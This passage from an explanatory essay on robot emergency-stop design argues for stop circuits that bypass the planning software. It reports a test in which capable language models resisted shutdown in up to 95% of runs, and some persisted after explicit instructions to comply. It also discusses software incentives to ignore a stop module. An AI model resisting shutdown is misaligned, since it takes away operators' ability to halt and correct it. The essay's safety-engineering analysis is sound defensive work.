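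Clear instructions don't always work so well. Thorstad discusses another software test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% in one model and 2% in another, but only to 72% in the third. The third still resisted 2% of the time when an instruction put shutdown above everything else.

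The three models date from 2025 and the task was harmless, so these rates can't predict how often a current robot would resist. But even a 2% rate would be far too high for an emergency stop, and hundreds of times the failure rate estimated earlier for a stop circuit.

### A stop that bypasses the planning software

Engineers address this by building a stop circuit that does not pass through the planning software. On a fixed arm, the safety controller and contactors form such a circuit. They stop the arm whatever score the software assigns to staying on, and however many sign errors it contains.

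Carey likewise argues for a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify, and that works even if the rest of the software contains serious errors. He also wants the rest of the software to have no reason to damage or ignore the module, and a small reason to keep it. A separate circuit meets the first demand, but not the two about the software's incentives. Engineers can partly make up for this by denying the software access to the safety settings and placing the button beyond the arm's reach.

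A separate circuit also avoids a drawback of some software solutions. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, trained simulated agents to be neutral about how long they run. The agents collect coins and can sometimes extend their run to collect more. A neutral agent chooses at random between a short and a long run, even when the long one would earn far more coins. With an independent stop, a robot can plan a full day's work and still halt whenever somebody presses the button.

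However, a circuit acts only after somebody presses the button or a sensor detects a danger. It doesn't make the arm wait for approval before swinging parts across the bench. Software that defers when uncertain could prevent some accidents that happen too quickly for a person to stop, so it is a useful addition to the circuit.

### Where the independence is lost

A humanoid that relies on its balance software to stop safely can't have a stop that is fully independent of software. If the planning software ran on the same computer, a fault in it could slow or block the stop. Designers can put balance and stopping on a separate controller that the planning software cannot change. The stop would still depend on software, but on a smaller and more stable program than the planner.

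A driverless car has a similar problem. It can brake without planning, but pulling over safely means finding a gap in the traffic and a place to park. An independent system could at least make the car stay still after a collision, as the Cruise car should have done.

In some robots, the stop depends on the robot's own software only because someone designed it that way. If a stop command is just another message to the planning software, that software determines whether the robot stops. This is easy to overlook with a robot that takes spoken instructions, because it may obey the word "stop" in every demonstration. Designers should treat the spoken command as a convenience and also give the robot a separate emergency stop.

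Even when the stop circuit is independent of the robot's software, the person who operates it may depend on that software for information. A remote supervisor who relies on the robot's own reports won't press the button if those reports leave out the danger. Software can leave out a danger by mistake. Uber's test car, for example, failed to recognise a pedestrian that its sensors had detected. Supervisors need at least one view of the robot that doesn't pass through its planning software, such as a separate camera on the wall.
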